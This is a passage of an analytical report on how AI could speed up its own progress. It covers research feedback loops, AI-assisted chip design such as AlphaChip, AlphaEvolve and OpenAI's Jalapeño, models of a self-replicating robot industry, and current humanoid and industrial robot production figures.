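A loop this weak can still speed up progress a lot while outside inputs keep growing. Suppose that more staff and chips alone would raise Anthropic's score by ten points a year. If each point adds 9% to research productivity and the threshold is 15%, each point leads to another 0.6 points through better research. The ten points bring six more, those six bring 3.6, and so on, until the total approaches 25. Once these effects have built up, progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI's help. If each point adds 5% instead, the total is 15 points and progress is one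 and a half times as fast. METR's figures imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.8 times, between the two.

In both cases, the first ten points come from outside the feedback loop, so progress would slow if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips. METR measured Anthropic's pace of progress while these inputs are still growing, whereas Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress would keep accelerating if the inputs stopped growing.

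The two studies also cover different periods. The 9% is an average over a period that ends in spring 2026, before Anthropic trained the unreleased models that METR examined. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising, and near the threshold a small rise makes a large difference. At 12% a point, the same ten points from outside would eventually become 50, and progress would be five times as fast as without AI, although the loop would still depend on outside inputs. A loop that has just passed the threshold can look like ordinary growth for a while, so a doubling of the pace doesn't show which side of the threshold the loop is on.

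## How AI helps to design and make better chips

Chips are an outside input to the software loop, but in the chip technology loop, AI helps to improve them. Engineers now use AI at nearly every stage of chip design, but its measured contribution is still small. A better design also takes years to reach most data centres.

### From specification to finished chip

Engineers begin with the architecture, deciding what the chip should do, how many processing units it needs and how data will move between those units and memory. Then they write the logic in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which looks much like ordinary program code. During verification, they simulate this logic and check it against the specification, because a mistake that reaches the factory can delay the chip by months.

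Next, software translates the logic into a list of tiny standard circuits and the connections between them. In the layout stage, engineers place every part on the silicon, usually starting with large blocks such as memory, and then route the wires. After checking the layout's timing, power use and compliance with the factory's rules, they send the finished layout to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The manufacturer makes masks, prints the circuits onto wafers layer by layer and packages the chips. Programmers also have to write kernels, the short programs that carry out a chip's most frequent calculations.

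As in AI research, AI helps most where a computer can check the result quickly. A test suite can check new logic or a new kernel in minutes, but a full check of a layout may take days, and testing a change to the manufacturing process requires a physical experiment.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

Google's AlphaChip chooses where to put the large blocks in a chip's layout. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the method to playing a game. The program starts with an empty grid and adds one block at a time. At the end it receives a reward, which is higher if the wires are likely to be short and the layout uncrowded. It trains on blocks from earlier chips before it works on new ones.

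Google uses AlphaChip to help lay out its own AI chips, called TPUs. In the TPU v5e, it placed 10 blocks, with wires 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. In Trillium, a later TPU, it placed 25 blocks, with wires 6.2% shorter. Shorter wires save power and time, but these figures don't measure how much the whole chip improved.

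Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip could lay out a chip in under six hours, matching or beating human experts. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. In their tests, AlphaChip did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and tends to keep those that improve it.

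In *That Chip Has Sailed*, three of AlphaChip's developers, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), rejected the original tests, objecting that the critics had skipped the practice stage, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped training too early and chosen outdated chip technology. For one processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without practice to approach what it could produce in six hours with it. The developers also pointed out that *Nature* had investigated the complaints, ordered a second peer review and upheld the paper.

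The critics then repeated their work with Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip. They ran about ten times as many experience-gathering processes as before and trained it for twice as long as recommended. They tested three designs in each of three chip technologies, one of them a modern 7-nanometre type. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, but AlphaChip did better on a measure of signal delays in six. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in nearly every case. On one four-core processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and Cadence's program fewer than three.

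This is the better evidence about the program Google released, because the critics published their data and scripts. It is weaker evidence about AlphaChip inside Google, where the program can practise on many real TPU designs. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would be unlikely to put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar chip project to support a research paper. That shows the layouts are good, but not that another program couldn't have produced them. They also describe a blind comparison in 2020 in which AlphaChip beat two commercial programs, but the software licences prevent them from publishing it in full. As of November 2025, Google had still not released all the code and data behind the original paper.

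### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another Google system, works on anything that engineers can write as a program and score automatically. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code, an automatic evaluator tests each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports gains in several parts of Google's computing:

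- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It had been running for over a year.
- A kernel for multiplying matrices became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- A version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel in language models, became up to 32.5% faster.
- AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google built the change into a forthcoming TPU after checking that the circuit still gave correct results.

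Google reported these figures itself, but most come from systems in daily use rather than a demonstration. The second item shows that a large improvement to one part can be a small improvement overall. Making the kernel 23% faster cut training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel originally took up about 5% of that time. Although 0.7% of Google's computers is a lot of machines, the world's AI computing power is growing 2.6-fold a year, so it increases by 0.7% in less than three days.

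Only the circuit belongs to the chip technology loop. The scheduling rule and the kernels are software, so Google could apply them to existing machines without waiting for new chips to be manufactured.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in TPU design. The system took two days to find better rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used it to make simulations of lithography, the printing of circuits with light, run several times faster. This is one of the few examples from manufacturing, and faster simulation does not by itself make a chip better.

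Google Cloud measured that its Ironwood chip carried out five times as many calculations in practice as the TPU v5p, from two generations earlier. The published gains from AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve are mostly a few per cent of a whole system, so people, larger chips and better manufacturing probably account for nearly all of the increase.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The most ambitious example of 2026 is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) says the team went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly because its own models helped. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the team's first hires, which is still very fast.

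OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, since both chips use the latest memory, and they roughly estimate that Jalapeño still performs better per megawatt. The tests did not include the long, multi-step tasks that AI agents do.

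It is much less clear how much of this advantage is due to AI. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI reduced the area of two kinds of arithmetic unit by 8% and 10%. If those units filled half the chip, the saving would be about 5% of its total area. The rest of the advantage could come from experienced engineers, newer memory and designing the chip only for language models.

AI's contribution to programming the chip looks larger. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts, and the team got three unplanned models running well within two months. A new chip is of little use until its software is ready, so AI help with programming could make it easier for developers to switch away from Nvidia.

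### What design-software companies claim

Most chip companies buy their design programs from Cadence, Synopsys or Siemens, all of which now sell AI agents that operate those programs. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) collected their claims and found that every speed figure came from a vendor or a customer.

| Company making the claim | Claimed gain | Work covered |
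|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times as fast | Producing validated logic, compared with its own tools without agents |
| Cadence | Over 40 times as fast | One verification loop, cut from five weeks to under a day |
| Empyrean | 4 times as fast | One layout task, cut from four weeks to one |
| Synopsys | 2 times as fast, 5 in select cases | From specification to verified logic, normally four to six months for a team |
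| Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer | 10% to 30% more productive | Writing logic code |

Synopsys claims a fiftyfold gain for a favourable case but only about a twofold gain for a job that occupies a team for months, though the figures are not directly comparable. Gains are also harder to find in layout, where a single software run can take days or weeks and an agent has to wait for it just as an engineer would. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents that Synopsys plans to make generally available by the end of 2026. Human engineers will still make the crucial approvals.

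An AI agent can already design a simple processor by itself. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a system that turned a 219-word specification into a verified, factory-ready layout in 12 hours. Commercial chips usually take 18 to 36 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. But the agent's processor was only about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011, and designing it took tens of billions of tokens. Hsu, an unaffiliated researcher, took an even simpler processor from logic to layout with a consumer AI subscription and one workstation. That makes the basic result credible, though neither project attempted anything like a leading AI chip.

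### Why economists think the loop could be strong

The case for a strong loop rests on the history of chips, not on what AI has done so far. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They measured research effort by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. This effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so doubling the number of transistors took far more research at the end of that period than at the start.

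Even so, the return on research was high. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Dividing 21 by four gives returns to research (r) of about 5. Forethought uses the same figure for the calculations per second that a dollar buys, but its central estimate for AI software is only 1.2.

If AI did all the research, the chip technology loop would also accelerate when r is above one, because a chip that does twice as much for the same price can run twice as many AI researchers. An estimate of 5 for r could be much too high and the true value could still be above one.

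But AI can supply only the thinking, while the research spending behind this estimate also paid for equipment, materials and experiments. Suppose thinking accounts for 40% of effective research effort and everything else stays fixed. Doubling the thinking then produces only 40% as many doublings of efficiency as doubling all the inputs would, and r falls from 5 to 2. It would fall below one if thinking's share were less than a fifth. Even this calculation may overestimate r, because it assumes that more thought can always make up for fewer experiments. If engineers can't improve a process without trying it on real wafers, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for test results from the factory.

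The other problem is that the estimate covers decades when chips were much further from their physical limits. Forethought expects perhaps another hundredfold improvement from the present kind of chip, which is less than seven doublings. Further gains would require quite different technology. Returns will probably fall as engineers use up the easier improvements. Forethought still estimates about a 65% chance that this loop could accelerate by itself, leaving aside regulation and conflict. That seems reasonable for a fully automated chip industry, but today's agents are far from able to run one.

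### Getting a better design into data centres

Design is only part of the time it takes to produce a new chip. OpenAI finished designing its Jalapeño chip in November 2025, after nine months of work. Shan and colleagues expect most of its production towards the end of 2027, about 33 months after design began. If AI halved the design time again, the whole process would be only 14% shorter. Changes that require a new factory take years longer.

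Companies then have to install the new chips alongside their existing ones. Suppose a company has one million chips, and a new design does twice as much computing for the same price and electricity. The table compares the company's total computing power after it installs chips of the new design with what it would have if it installed the same number of the old design.

| How the company installs the new chips | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
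|---|---|---|
| 250,000 a year, each replacing an old chip | 25% | 50% |
| 250,000 a year, with all old chips still running | 20% | 33% |
| Enough to double the number of chips each year, with all old chips still running | 50% | 75% |

In the first row, the company has 750,000 old chips and 250,000 new ones after a year. Each new chip is equal to two old ones, so the total is equivalent to 1.25 million old chips. This case is likely when a data centre has no spare electricity. In the last row, three quarters of all chips are new after two years, so the company already has most of the benefit.

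A better design spreads fastest when companies are buying chips quickly. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives projected TPU shipments of 4.3 million in 2026, 10 million in 2027 and more than 35 million in 2028. About 70% of the three-year total would ship in 2028. If every TPU shipped that year used a new design with twice the computing power, the total computing power of all three years' TPUs would be about 70% higher by the end of 2028 than with the old design. A shortage of memory or processors would slow both the growth in the number of chips and the spread of better designs.

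A new chip may directly help with only some parts of AI development. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Jalapeño isn't meant for training new models. The chip could still run AI systems that do research, or serve customers, which would free other chips for training.

Even if r is high, these delays limit how fast chips can improve. If r is 2 and the first doubling of chip efficiency takes two years, the next three should take about 17, 12 and 8.5 months. To keep to that schedule, companies would have to work on several generations at once, as OpenAI is already doing with Jalapeño's two successors. But the AI designing each new generation would still run mostly on much older chips, because the latest ones would not yet have shipped in large numbers.

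## Robots building robots: how an automated industry could copy itself

Even the best chip design needs factories, power plants and mines, and people still build and run nearly all of them. In the chip production loop, robots would take over this work and also build the factories that make more robots, so industry could grow without more human workers.

### The input that factories can't make

A steel mill can supply the steel for another mill, but not the workers to run it. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that capital builds up as output grows, whereas labour does not. At present the two are complements, so extra machines add little without people to run them. Companies have therefore put most of their inventive effort into making each worker more productive, which has raised productivity in rich countries by about 2% a year since the Industrial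 Revolution.

The shortage of workers also keeps investment low. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) notes that people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital. Investing much more today would be pointless because no workers would be free to staff the additional factories.

This changes if machines can do all the work. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

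output = machines × output per machine + workers × output per worker

Suppose each machine can build half a machine a year, after allowing for wear, and its owners reinvest everything. 100 machines become 150 after one year, 225 after two and 338 after three, even if the number of workers never changes. This growth is exponential and needs no new inventions. If machines also get better at building machines, the growth rate rises.

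The machines in this example have to include the whole supply chain. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell points out that in one sense nobody has yet completely automated anything. A factory may run without staff, but people still did much of the work that went into its machines. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a whole array of factories to copy itself, rather than any single robot. Some of these factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce everything they contain.

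### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's lunar factory

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. This contradicted a well-known argument that self-copying is impossible because the machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes von Neumann's design for a machine that copies itself. The machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and carries its instructions on a tape. It picks up one part after another, throws back those it doesn't need and joins the right ones together. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape onto a blank tape in the new machine and switches the new machine on. The tape has to describe only the body, because the machine can copy the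 tape without a description of it. Von Neumann later proved that self-copying is possible in a more abstract model, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states.

The sea of parts leaves out most of the practical difficulty. Von Neumann saw that copying becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. For example, a robot could "reproduce" just by putting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Engineers call the missing requirement closure, meaning that the system supplies everything it needs. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, full closure requires a factory to make all of its own parts and every tool needed to make them.

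A NASA summer study in 1980 tried to design such a factory for the Moon. Rockets would deliver a 100-ton "seed." Its robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, and other sections would make parts and assemble them into machines under a roof of solar cells. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists the seed's power use as 1.7 megawatts. If the factory doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years and produce around two gigawatts.

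The team assumed the one-year copying time, partly because earlier studies had used similar figures, so it does not support later estimates of about a year. The work on closure was more original. Earlier designs could make at most 90% to 96% of their own materials, whereas the NASA team aimed for 100% and avoided rare elements to get there. The team also included a seven-ton chip factory, which looks very optimistic compared with today's chip factories.

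The last few per cent matter because the amount needed grows with the factory. If each 100-ton copy needs four tons of parts from Earth, the 512 copies added in the tenth year would need more than 2,000 tons. The lunar factory could keep doubling every year only if deliveries from Earth doubled too. An automated industry on Earth would have the same problem with any part that only people can make.

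The NASA design did not require closure of information. People on Earth could have operated the machines by remote control and supplied the knowledge the factory lacked. In the recent proposals, AI would do this.

### From human workers to very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar, who call their essay a rough research note, divide the growth of such an industry into three stages. It begins with people. AI may be able to plan and supervise physical work before robots can carry it out, for example by watching through a worker's phone camera and giving advice from moment to moment. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold:

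- Individual workers become about twice as productive. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Firms become about three times as productive through better planning and organisation, which would bring the average firm up to the level of today's best.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people whose office jobs AI has taken over move to physical work.

Multiplying these factors gives twelve, which the essay rounds down to ten. The doubling of the workforce is doubtful, because new workers need machines to work with. Many factories could add night shifts, but a second crew would add nothing at a power plant that already runs day and night. Many former office workers might also refuse the jobs. Even a full tenfold rise would happen only once, because industry still could not make more workers.

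In the second stage, robots gradually replace the people. Many of the first robots may be human-shaped, because most existing equipment is designed for human hands and height. Later factories would not need that equipment or human-shaped robots. Once robots can do every physical job, including building robots and their factories, industry can copy itself.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things on a very small scale. Smaller things generally copy themselves faster. Bacteria, for example, reproduce faster than animals. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts by Binder, suggests that most industrial processes run five times as fast when everything is a fifth of the size, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose industry at the scale of molecules, so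 this stage is far more speculative than robot factories.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

The robot doubling time is how long a stock of robots and their factories would need to produce a second stock of equal size. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines.

One essay estimates how quickly factories could reproduce their own value. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the essay gives billions, but the official figures are in trillions). If all that output were new capital, manufacturers would take about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6) to match the value of their existing capital.

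The estimate has to be corrected for construction time, since complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time. Labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robot labour would not be free, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that. They also think that AI control of the machines could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which would bring it to a year or less. The last of these corrections has the largest effect and the least evidence behind it, and without it the estimate stays at about two years.

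The other estimate is of how long a robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night works three times as many hours, and if AI controls it as well as the best workers control their bodies, it does twice as much per hour. Its work is then worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

But today's price of a robot is based on its maker spreading the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in two years, the factory has to pay for itself in two years, so its cost per robot rises fivefold. Over those two years, the robot earns $480,000, nearly five times its current price, which would roughly cover the higher cost even if the factory accounted for the whole price. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks, which would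 be extremely expensive, if possible at all. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it, assuming that half of a robot's present cost pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free, and again arrive at about a year.

Another weakness of the payback calculation is that it values the robot's work at today's wages, which are high partly because workers are scarce. A large supply of robots would ease that scarcity. Payback time can also be a poor guide to growth. In Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double because it also has to double its steel mills, machine tools and power plants.

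Both estimates of the doubling time are rough. The main text of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests about a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". Either would be much faster than the most recent doubling of the world's robots, which took six years.

### Why later doublings could be faster

Products usually get cheaper to make as an industry produces more of them, a pattern economists call an experience curve. If robots and their factories come to cost half as much to make, the same industry can produce twice as many in a year, and its doubling time halves.

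Industries differ in how much production experience they need to halve costs. In studies that Davidson and Hadshar collected, production had to double between 1 and 2.5 times in computer hardware, between 1 and 10 times in chemicals, and between 2 and 10 times in energy. For the economy as a whole, it had to double about 3 times. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. The table shows the resulting growth if the first doubling took 12 months.

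| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 2 years |
| 3 | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6, 4.8 | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 5.8 years |
| Costs never fall | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |

The top row deserves the most scepticism. The only figure of 1 for robots comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that did not publish its raw data. More importantly, the cost of everything in the network has to fall, and power plants may not follow the same curve as robots. If robots make up a tenth of the capital and only their cost halves, the whole network gets just 5% cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of capital with a poor experience curve could slow the rest down.

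### Binder's calculation

A single ratio of output to capital doesn't show which goods the factories make. American manufacturers produce plenty of goods, such as breakfast cereal, that can't be used to build a steel mill. Binder's calculation accounts for this by tracking goods from one industry to another.

The principle is easiest to see in an economy with only one good, a machine that makes more machines. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 70 cents' worth of new machines a year, after replacing those that wear out. If the economy puts each new machine to work at once, it grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by 0.7, or about one year. If people consume half of the output, they reinvest only 35 cents and doubling takes two years. If they reinvest all of it, but new machines take a year to come into use,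 doubling takes about 19 months. The delay adds less than a year because the machines already in use keep producing.

Real industries need one another's goods in different proportions, which input-output tables record. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. For each industry, the table gives the value of what it buys from every other industry per dollar of its own output, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. Entries are in dollars, but they follow the physical quantities fairly closely. In 1945, Leontief used such tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

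Von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which an economy like this can expand. It must produce enough of every good to satisfy

output = goods used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

If people consume nothing, everything left after the first two uses becomes new capital. The mix of goods has to be right, since an economy with too much steel and too few machine tools can't turn the extra steel into factories. At one mix, all industries can grow together at the highest shared rate, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate.

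Binder applied the method to 402 American industries, using tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set. The calculation replaces workers with robots and computing but otherwise keeps the production methods of that year. The resulting economy could double in about a year. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Tables for other rich countries give similar results, with doubling times from about 1 year in France to 1.8 years in Germany if labour is free.

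The same post adds the complications one at a time. Its growth rates correspond to these doubling times:

| What the calculation includes | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
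| Also delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Also consumption of a little under half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's article says that the economy would double in well under two years with construction delays, which agrees with the fourth row. It also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, but that figure holds only if there are no delays and mining gets no more expensive. With delays and rising mining costs included, two to three years is a better estimate.

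The article also understates the effect of robot and chip costs when it says that a tenfold increase would not slow growth significantly. In the technical post, making robots ten times as expensive and the need for computing ten times as large lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, which is still very fast but considerably slower.

People may not want to reinvest half of everything an automated industry produces. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day, and Binder answered that companies and countries would compete. If two countries start out equal, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output after two years. That is a strong motive for rivals who fear each other, but it may not persuade a government whose voters would prefer new houses now. The calculation shows how fast an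 automated industry could grow, but actual growth would depend on how much people chose to reinvest.

### Starting from today's economy

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift to the right mix industry by industry, under the constraint that no one's consumption falls.

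Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity and other utilities grow much more slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. With half of output reinvested and an average construction delay of half a year, utility output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

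The time needed to double total output depends only weakly on the size of the initial investment. In a simpler version of the model, investors put part of the old economy's output into a new, fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13% of output each year, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in just 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times less makes the process take only a little more than twice as long because the automated sector doubles many times along the way. Tearing down offices for their materials saves a few months at most.

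Physical goods would become more expensive in the early years, because investors would bid against everyone else for machinery and building crews. Binder thinks factories might even employ more people for a while.

### What the calculation assumes

Binder assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and that such an AI could also control robots. The argument is that remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and now perform surgery with them, so the machines themselves are good enough. The evidence that AI could control them is weaker, because a job like animation doesn't require feeling that a bolt is about to break. Today's AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but these tasks are much easier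 than repairing a steel mill.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That is a fair description, since Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

History suggests that full automation could take a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that companies have automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, half of the tasks that need people today would still need them in 34 years. They describe the measurement as heroic, and it comes from an AI research tool that they plan to improve on. AI that could do any cognitive task would presumably speed up automation, but we don't know by how much.

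Binder's growth rate is probably too low because it is based on the production methods of 2017. Factories without people need no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. They could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because in a fast-growing economy a machine does most of its useful work in its first few years. Some old methods would become attractive again. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that changes like these would give a doubling time of four to eight months.

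The table's broad categories may, however, hide bottlenecks. Binder's table sorts an economy's millions of products into 402 industries. Suppose an industry makes a hundred products and can double its output of 99 of them in a year, but needs four years for the last. The industry's average looks fast, but if every customer needs the last product, they all have to wait for it.

Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, and several readers of Binder's posts expected chip-making to be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build much more capacity in advance, but conceded that a bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector". Even a product that accounts for a small share of the cost can limit growth if nothing can replace it. More spending can add chip factories, but building them takes years, as the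 memory shortage shows.

A table of purchases also leaves out skill. It can show what a manufacturer pays for lenses, but not how the lens maker's staff learned to polish them. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, so an automated factory would have to learn it by trial and error or by watching people work. But once an AI has learned to polish a lens, its developers can copy the skill to a thousand machines at once, whereas each human apprentice needs years of training. Unwritten skills therefore seem more likely to delay the first automated factories than to slow later ones.

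### If a few tasks still need people

Binder has a good reply to the objection that some tasks will be hard to automate. If people are still necessary for one task in 20, the workers who used to do the other 19 can move to that one. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by that time AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks.

An industry could also copy itself with only some jobs automated, since an economy can build more mines, factories and power plants without automating the work of doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that machines that copy themselves can drive rapid growth even if making consumer goods still requires people.

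Binder's reply is weaker if the remaining tasks need rare skills. A retired accountant can learn to carry parts across a factory, but probably not to adjust one of ASML's machines. Growth would then depend on how quickly people could learn those skills, and twentyfold growth might be well out of reach.

The reply also depends on how long the last tasks take to automate. Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings. Starting from today's economy, that would take roughly a decade if the first few doublings are as slow as Binder's model suggests. At the historical rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate, companies would automate only about 18% of the remaining tasks in that time, which would raise the limit from 20-fold to about 24-fold. Beyond that, output could grow only as fast as people became more productive at the tasks they still had to do, or AI took over more of them.

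## How quickly robot production can grow today

An automated industry that copied itself might double in a year or two. Today's robots are far from able to run such an industry, so people still build the robot factories and do much of the work in them. Until that changes, growth in production depends on whether robots become useful enough to sell in large numbers, and on how quickly manufacturers can then build more factories and obtain more parts.

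### What manufacturers make now

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Output doubled every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
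| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Arms do most of the robot work in factories, and their production has grown the slowest. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a newer count from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that more than 600,000 industrial robots were installed in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The federation expects annual installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. That is about 7% a year, a rate that would double installations in about ten years.

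The six-month doubling time of humanoid production is a poor guide to future growth. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. If the trend continued, manufacturers would be making about 75 million a year by 2031.

Growth already seems a little slower. Counterpoint Research (2026) expects shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, about 3.1 times as many as in 2025, or a doubling roughly every seven months. That forecast may be slightly low. According to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 for the year so far, so the same number in the fourth quarter would bring the total to about 54,000.

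Other counts differ a lot. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research counted 22,000 humanoids worldwide, and WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives another firm's figure of 19,100. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone. This last figure is hard to believe. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree, the second largest, had built about 18,000 by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Together these two companies shipped about three quarters of the humanoids in Counterpoint's first-half count. The industry body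 may be counting machines that others don't call humanoids.

Tesla has much larger plans but little output so far. In October 2026 it began making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on a production line designed for a million robots a year. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla has not said how many it has made. Elon Musk wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). But Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that Musk does not expect to deliver any to customers until late 2027, because the hands, durability and AI all need more work.

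### What buyers do with humanoids

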